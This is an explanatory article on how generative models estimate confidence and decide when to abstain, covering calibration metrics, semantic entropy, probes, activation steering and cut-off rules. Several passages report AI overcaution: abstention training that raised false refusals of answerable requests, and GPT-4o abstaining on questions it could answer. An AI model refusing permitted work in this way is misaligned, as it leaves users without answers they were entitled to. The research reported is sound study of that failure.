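# Making generative models abstain when uncertain, in text, images, video and other outputs

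## What confidence and abstention mean for a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and produces new material of the same kind. Large language models such as ChatGPT write text, while text-to-image and text-to-video models turn a written request into a picture or a clip. By default, these models return something for nearly every request, whether or not the result is likely to be right. Abstention means giving no output and telling the user so. To abstain when it should, a system needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be correct. Researchers call this estimate confidence.

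Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Video models fail in a similar way. When Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, asked for a clip of "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach, the model showed Albert Einstein, with no sign of doubt.

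Part of the cause is how developers train and grade these systems. Most language-model tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only raise the score, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* that developers train image generators to always produce an image. A request for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo therefore produces a polished picture of an invented mascot.

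### Score, cut-off and action

A system that abstains has three parts. The confidence score is a number attached to one output, meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be correct or of good quality (an uncertainty score is the same information with the sign reversed). The threshold is the confidence below which the system abstains. The action is what the system does when it abstains. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives the standard formal version: for an input x, return the prediction f(x) if the confidence κ(x) reaches the threshold, and otherwise withhold it. For a fixed model, performance depends on how well κ separates likely successes from likely failures.

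Withholding the output is the simplest response to uncertainty, but often a poor one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so the useful response is to ask for it. A system can also deliver the output and flag the doubtful parts, leaving the viewer to decide whether to rely on them. *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty* (Perez, Elistratov and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant of the image generator Stable Diffusion that identifies uncertain regions of its pictures, and *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a method that marks such regions in red inside generated video. Papers differ on what counts as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include caveats and partial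 answers, so abstention rates from different papers may not be comparable.

A system can decide whether to abstain before or after it generates an output. Deciding afterwards lets it score the actual output, but it must generate that output first. Deciding beforehand avoids that work, and a system can, for instance, check whether a question is ambiguous before answering it. But a check on the request alone cannot catch an error in a particular output. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe one method, which is to replace the model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and continue training on the result. They also cite studies in which such training increased false refusals, meaning refusals of requests the model could have met. Developers can similarly train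 image editors to decline edits that the picture makes impossible.

Filtering is closely related to abstention and easily confused with it. In filtering, someone generates a batch of outputs, ranks them by confidence and discards the lowest, but no user's request is refused. Much of the work on images goes no further than filtering.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The paper compares an old, small image classifier with a much deeper one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

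Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that are right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Ranking is a separate matter, usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random confidence scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the AUROC does not reflect how accurate the model is. A model that is wrong nine times in ten can still have an AUROC of 1.

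The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, which means the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30. A penalty equal to the plain distance |p − y| is not proper. It would reward exaggeration, because stating 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 1.0 only 0.30. The log-likelihood, the standard training objective for classifiers, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

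The measures can disagree badly. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three ways of scoring them (the ECE uses ten equal bins):

| Score | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

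Score A ranks every correct answer above every error, so a cut-off at 0.95 removes exactly the four errors. But it is poorly calibrated, since every answer it scores at 0.93 is wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining, because any cut-off keeps all ten answers or none. It still gets a better Brier score than A, because the Brier score combines calibration and ranking. Score C keeps A's ranking but spreads the values further apart. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps the ranking but can change the calibration.

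A developer who can tune the cut-off on examples with known answers mainly needs confidence scores that rank answers well. Calibration matters when a person reads the scores, or when the developer sets a rule such as "abstain below 80%" without examples to tune it on.

The user's experience depends on coverage, the share of requests on which the system gives an output, and selective risk, the share of those outputs that are wrong. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from which both quantities can be calculated. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, so its coverage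 was 99% and its selective risk about 76%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, so its coverage was 48% and its selective risk still about 54%. It got far fewer questions wrong than o4-mini and answered nearly as many correctly (22% against 24%).

### Vague requests and unknown subjects

Uncertainty about an output can come from the request or from the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more training data would not remove. For example, Mei and colleagues use the request "A cat doing something", which doesn't specify what the cat does, so training the model on more cats would not resolve the uncertainty. A typo can also make a request ambiguous. In *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) shortened "fish" to "fis", which could lead to an image of a fish or a fist.

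Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. For example, Franchi and colleagues asked for a picture of Kishida Fumio, then prime minister of Japan. A model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, could not have learned what he looks like.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A vague request calls for a clarifying question, while an unknown subject calls for withholding the output, looking the subject up, or more training. Some questions fit neither kind. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their test questions into six situations: the answer is unknown to anyone, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A question with a false premise may be precise and concern a well-known subject,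 but the model should still decline to answer it as asked.

### How images come out of noise

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates, so a developer with access to the model can use these probabilities as a rough first measure of confidence. Most image and video generators don't provide such a direct measure.

*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) describes how diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. In training, the software mixes a picture with random noise in known proportions, from a little noise to almost all noise, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step. The prompt guides every step, and different starting noise leads to a different picture.

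Flow-matching models also turn noise into pictures, but by a slightly different method. Training connects samples of noise to training pictures with straight lines, and the network learns which way to move at each point along them. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows these directions in small steps: new position = old position + step size × learned direction. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) treats diffusion as a special case of this scheme. Straighter paths need fewer steps, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper that covers both methods.

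Neither procedure produces a probability that the picture is right. Franchi and colleagues add that even when a model supplies a probability over pixels, it would not help much, because changing the brightness or contrast can shift it a great deal without changing the picture's meaning. They give the example of a picture of a zebra with its black and white stripes swapped, which differs greatly from the original pixel by pixel but still shows a zebra.

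The usual way around this is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures, arranged so that items with similar meaning get similar lists. The best-known source of image embeddings is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. In an example from *Generative Models* (2026), the words "a photo of a cat" therefore land close to a photo of a cat. Jazbec and colleagues found pixel differences uninformative as a basis for uncertainty and measured disagreement between pictures' CLIP embeddings instead. A score built this way has CLIP's limits. If pictures of two different people get nearly the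 same embedding, the score will register little difference between them.

### Why text methods do not carry straight over

If a model gives three different dates for a person's birthday, the disagreement is evidence that it is guessing, because only one date can be right. But many different images are correct for the prompt "a cat napping", so ten different napping cats show no error, and a score that simply counted disagreement would wrongly penalize them. Outputs can also agree closely and all be wrong, as they would if a model drew Albert Einstein on every run for the prompt "Jeff Einstein".

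"Correct" also has to be defined. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in image generators, separates factual correctness from whether the picture contains the objects named in the prompt and whether it looks good, which other tests measure. Wang and colleagues turn the definition into checklists. For a celebrity working in a Chinese field in the 1970s, the checklist includes whether the face is recognisable, whether the clothes suit a rural commune of the period, and whether the hoe has the traditional form. In medicine the standard can be stricter. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) measures agreement with the patient's true anatomy, because a scan may look convincing and still get the anatomy wrong.

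Quality on such scales is a matter of degree. Coverage can still be measured in the same way, but selective risk, when defined as the share of wrong outputs, can't be calculated until someone decides how many failed checks make a picture wrong. The ECE has the same problem, and Mei and colleagues do not use it for video. They test whether higher uncertainty goes with lower quality across a set of clips. They call this calibration, although it measures how well uncertainty ranks the clips by quality.

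The last obstacle is the amount of computation required. Asking a language model for a birthday ten times takes little, but one of the image methods that Franchi and colleagues adapted needs about 50 times the computation of generating a single picture. The video method of Mei and colleagues generates 100 clips to score one request (ten clips for each of ten more detailed versions of the prompt). A system can hardly use such methods to score everything it produces.

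### Lack of knowledge and refusal on safety grounds

A model may also decline because the request is harmful. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into things the model cannot do and things it should not do. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes matched questions that illustrate the difference. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie has no answer because the novel does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock is clear and answerable, but a model may decline it as harmful.

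A confidence score addresses only doubt about the answer, but a model may also decline a request it is able to answer, such as how to pick a lock. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) compared requests that three models answered with requests they declined, with and without safety instructions, and found broadly similar uncertainty in both groups. A cut-off on the uncertainty measures would therefore not have reproduced the refusals.

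Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety are nonetheless related inside the models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one harmful, and an acceptable counterpart to each. In six language models, they measured how internal activity differed between each refused prompt and its counterpart. The differences for the two kinds of refusal pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike (1 would mean identical). Simple classifiers trained on this activity to detect harmful requests also identified unanswerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained to detect unanswerable requests identified harmful ones with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

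Itai and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a small language model's internal signal for one kind of abstention also changed how often it abstained for other reasons. Training a model to admit ignorance may therefore change how often it refuses for safety reasons, and vice versa. A developer who changes one has reason to measure both separately, since a combined refusal rate would hide the effect.

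## Estimating a language model's confidence when it answers

A confidence score for a written answer can come from four places: the probabilities the model gives its own words, the agreement among several answers to the same question, the model's statement of how sure it is, and the activity inside the network. The choice depends on how much access the user has to the model. Some companies let customers see only the text a model writes, and others also return the probabilities. If a model's weights are openly published, all four sources are available.

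### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which can serve as a confidence score.

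Length distorts this score. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.36, while two tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.49, so the longer answer scores lower even though each of its tokens had a higher probability. Developers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still describes such scores as biased by length.

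Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty. In "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", the date is the uncertain part, but the other words pull the average up. One alternative is to use the most uncertain token, measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, summed over every token the model could have written at that point. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about pictures, found that the highest token entropy in an answer predicted errors better than the average did.

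Raw probabilities also tend to be too high. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their paper on calibration, divides every logit by the same number τ before the softmax. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) chose τ for OpenAI's GPT-4o by minimising the ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and got 4.1. On a question with four options, where the other three share the remaining probability equally, this lowers a raw probability of 0.99 to 0.57 and one of 0.90 to 0.43. After scaling, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.046 and its AUROC 0.90. Scaling keeps the options of each question in the same order, so it never changes the answer, and it usually improves the ranking of answers across questions very little.

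Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, but the developer needs access to them. For a closed model, a developer can run the answer through a second, open model and use that model's token entropy. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first model's.

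Confidence estimates typically fail when the model gives nearly all the probability to a wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. Among these, the small remaining entropy still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen-8B.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can bring different answers. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai are an example. But answers can also differ in wording and agree in substance, and a score based on the exact text would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures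 disagreement about meaning instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with random sampling on.
2. Use another model to judge whether one answer implies another. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Take the share p of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p ln p.

If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten have the same meaning, they form one group and the entropy is −1 ln 1 = 0, however much the wording varies. Ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 in the first example.

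The original version weights the groups by the model's token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers, as in the example, works about as well, so the method can be used with models that return only text. But ten samples require ten times as much generation as a single answer, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs much less computation.

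The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Long texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different events without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to every question, and averaged the entropies for each claim.

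Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. It estimates how widely the model spreads its probability over different meanings, not which meaning is true. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it 98% of the time, ten samples will all repeat it in about 82% of cases (0.98 to the tenth power). The estimated entropy is then 0, the same as for a well-known fact. Taking a hundred samples would not help, because they would only estimate the same distribution more precisely.

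Models fairly often repeat the same wrong answer when sampled several times. When *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B, about 12% of the model's hallucinations were identical all ten times. Among the high-probability errors in *The Alignment Paradox*, over 68% persisted across ten new samples. Agreement between samples was barely better than chance at detecting errors there, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. Pooling answers from several different models, as *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes, can partly help because the other models' answers can outnumber one model's repeated mistake. Pooling fails if most of the models share the same misconception.

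### Confidence stated in words or numbers

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This takes a line in the prompt and a few extra tokens, and it works with any model.

The wording of a request for a model's confidence affects how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared four versions of the request on three sets of questions and four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini. The average AUROC was 0.72 when the model reasoned, answered and then gave a percentage, and 0.75 when it gave two candidate answers with a confidence for each. The best version, which scored 0.77, had the model list several candidates plus "none of the above" and divide 100% among them. Converting phrases such as "I am not very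 sure" into numbers gave 0.70. Wang and Zhang suggest that the best version works because it makes the model compare alternatives.

The usual failure is overconfidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B got 26% right, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.64 when it stated its confidence as a plain percentage. Having it divide 100% among candidate answers cut the error to 0.20. In the tests on questions about pictures, 81% of the readable confidence statements were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found milder overconfidence in an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts news events. Its forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time.

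Large recent models do better, but not all recent models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367, the worst in the study. Under the usual formula, stating 50% for every answer would score 0.25. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The verdicts of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Reinforcement learning can also improve stated confidence, as a later section describes.

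A variant called P(True) combines asking the model about its answer with measuring token probabilities. As *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes it, the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This avoids the round, high percentages that models tend to give when asked for a number, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

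### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer will be right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form,

p(right) = σ(w · h + b),

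where h is the hidden state, w and b are values that the probe learns from examples, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using only 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model had solved 1,600 and failed 400. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The researchers tried each layer, repeatedly fitting the probe on four fifths of the problems and testing it on the remaining fifth. Layer 25 did best, with an AUROC of 0.93.

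Hidden states predict errors much better when a probe can be trained on labelled answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on right and wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.89 for Mistral-7B, while the best measure that used no labels, the overall size of the hidden state, reached 0.62. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced an option for developers without labelled answers, which is to train the probe to predict semantic entropy. Repeated sampling is then needed only to build the probe. These probes were somewhat less accurate than methods that need ten times as much computation to run, and they would presumably miss consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

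Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and may fail on questions unlike those it learned from. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Later evidence is more encouraging. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, better than the models' stated confidence did. For the news forecaster, a probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities, and it kept its advantage on questions from two news sources outside its training data.

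Probes do not always beat simpler scores. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two on computer code. For DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and token entropy had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUROC was 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for log-probability. Anyone with access to a model's hidden states also has its token probabilities, so it makes sense to try those first.

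### The GPT-4o abstention experiment

All four scores let a developer decide from outside the model whether to use an answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether models also rely on their own confidence when they choose between answering and abstaining. They turned SimpleQA, the factual test described earlier, into multiple-choice questions with four options, and ran 1,000 of these questions in four phases, mainly on GPT-4o.

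In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of four options, and it got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers recorded its temperature-scaled confidence in each choice. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for not answering. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, it gave about 337 fewer right answers and about 229 fewer wrong ones.

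Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip. Its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how much relevant material a search turned up. To find the point where the model switches, the researchers fitted the curve

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

which crosses 50% at a confidence of about 77%. The switch is gradual. By the fitted slope, GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence. Nor is 77% a fixed property of the model. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A bolder prompt would probably have given a lower figure.

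The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention. This required access to hidden states, so the researchers switched to Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged its activations over each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked through 500 new questions. Without any intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, adding the difference cut abstention to 7.0% and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

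Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This split calls for some caution because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so their intervention partly encodes the decision to abstain. The experiment still shows that activity related to confidence controls whether Gemma answers.

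In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated cut-off, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the cut-off rose, but it didn't follow the instruction literally. In the fitted model, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the cut-off equals 1.80 × confidence − 97.6. At 80% confidence, that cut-off is about 46%, so GPT-4o would abstain half the time when the instruction was to answer. Gemma hardly reacted to the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the cut-off was 100%. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 80% sure" into a prompt therefore does not get an 80% cut-off. Applying the cut-off outside the model, as the next section describes, avoids this problem.

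The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in words. In all four models they analysed, this rating was worse than the scaled token probability at separating right from wrong answers. It still helped predict abstention after they accounted for the token probability, so the two appear to capture partly different information.

### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that affects whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers traced how internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) influenced one another as Claude answered. They found a circuit, on by default, that makes Claude state that it has too little information to answer. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for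 known entities switch the circuit off and Claude answers. Claude does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stays on and Claude declines to say what sport he plays.

To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking Claude about Batkin. Claude then claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same misfire can happen without intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, that familiarity may be enough to switch off the default refusal, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude, asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, named a famous paper by other people. Familiarity with a subject is a poor substitute for confidence in a particular answer, and asking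 about an obscure detail of a famous person's life is a good way to test for the difference.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now, and other models may work differently.

### Comparisons from 2026

Wang and Zhang's study, the broadest recent comparison of methods that need only a model's text, covers 24 of them. The table shows averages for some of the main methods over three question sets and four models. "Deg" scores how strongly the sampled answers support one another overall, without sorting them into groups.

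| Method | Answers sampled | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 100% divided among candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Deg | 5 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100% divided among candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

A single well-designed question about confidence ranked answers about as well as semantic entropy with five samples. Combining the two ideas did better than either alone. SteerConf, a more elaborate hybrid that asks the same question with prompts ranging from cautious to bold, matched the best AUROC in the table but had an ECE of 0.16. Averaging can worsen calibration when a model is already accurate. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, GPT-5-mini's plain percentages had an ECE of 0.01 from one answer and 0.11 when averaged over five, because a few stray answers lowered the confidence.

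Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, ranked 16 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using answers given without written reasoning, and got a different order. Deg and a closely related method came first, followed by the probability of the whole answer, with stated confidence and P(True) behind both. Model size probably explains much of the disagreement, since this ranking comes from models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Ou and colleagues found that methods based on self-assessment improved with size. They also found tasks on which agreement between sampled answers failed to indicate correctness. For example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than random, for the smallest Qwen3 model on school mathematics.

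In the September 2026 study of questions about pictures, a sampling method did best for 11 of 12 models. It samples ten answers and computes a refined semantic entropy that allows for degrees of similarity between them. P(True) came second and roughly matched it for the largest models. The entropy of the most uncertain token scored 0.04 to 0.09 AUROC below the best method, a modest loss given that it needs only about a tenth as much generation.

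### Choosing among the four

With a large model that returns only text, it is sensible to start by asking it to divide 100% among several candidate answers and "none of the above". If errors would have serious consequences, averaging the percentages from five attempts is worth the extra computation. With a small model, agreement among repeated answers is a better guide, since small models assess themselves poorly.

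Token probabilities, when available, are the natural first choice for short answers and multiple-choice questions, and for services that must score every request. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to test temperature scaling and to check whether ranking answers by their most uncertain token works better than ranking them by the average over all their tokens.

A probe makes sense when the developer runs an open model, has a thousand or more labelled answers, and expects users' questions to resemble the ones behind those answers. It is worth maintaining only if it outperforms the token probabilities on questions it wasn't trained on. The developer should test it again when the subject matter changes.

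A system can reduce the computation needed for sampling by first computing a quick confidence score for every answer, then resampling only the doubtful ones. This misses confident errors, but drawing more samples from the same model would miss most of them too. Where those errors matter most, as with drug doses or legal citations, the extra computation is better used to check the answer against a trusted source or a different model.

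## Setting the cut-off below which the model abstains

The right cut-off depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with no answer. Suppose a correct output earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong output loses L points. An output with probability p of being correct then has an average score of

p − L × (1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer gains (L = 1), the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For L = 3 the cut-off is 75%, for L = 9 it is 90%, and for L = 100 it is 99%. If mistakes cost nothing, the cut-off is zero and the system should always answer.

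Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Recent papers write the payoffs differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −τ for a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. The cut-off is τ in the first scheme and t in the second. These are all the same rule, because adding the same number to all three payoffs, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, never changes which choice is best.

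L, the penalty for a wrong answer, has to be chosen to suit the application. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) also include the work of checking answers, which can take hours for a formal proof. Abstaining can have disadvantages too, for example if the user then has to wait for a specialist. If abstaining loses c points, the cut-off falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.4, it falls from 75% to 65%.

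### A worked example

Suppose a developer grades a system's answers to 1,000 held-out questions, which played no part in building the system. Sorted by confidence, the answers form five bands of 200, with accuracies of 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 25%. The table shows what happens as the system answers questions from more of the bands.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
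|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 20% | 5% | 180 | 160 | 100 |
| Top two | 40% | 10% | 320 | 240 | 0 |
| Top three | 60% | 17% | 400 | 200 | −400 |
| Top four | 80% | 25% | 400 | 0 | −1,200 |
| All five | 100% | 35% | 300 | −400 | −2,500 |

Answering everything gives 650 right answers and 350 wrong, so the score at L = 3 is 650 − 3 × 350 = −400. Answering only the top two bands gives 360 right and 40 wrong, which scores 360 − 3 × 40 = +240. This is the highest score available, consistent with the rule, because only these two bands are more than 75% accurate.

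The cut-off applies to each answer, not to the average, though the two are easy to confuse. If a developer with L = 3 applies the 75% cut-off to average accuracy, the system can answer as long as its selective risk stays at or below 25%. It would then answer in the top four bands and score 0, the same as if it never answered. The third and fourth bands lose 40 and 200 points, which cancels the gains from the first two.

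### Overconfident scores

The rule requires the true probability of being correct, which language models often overstate. Suppose the model in the example reports average confidences of 99, 96, 90, 80 and 60% for the five bands. If a cut-off of 75% is applied to these confidences, the model answers questions in the top four bands, and its score drops from 240 to 0.

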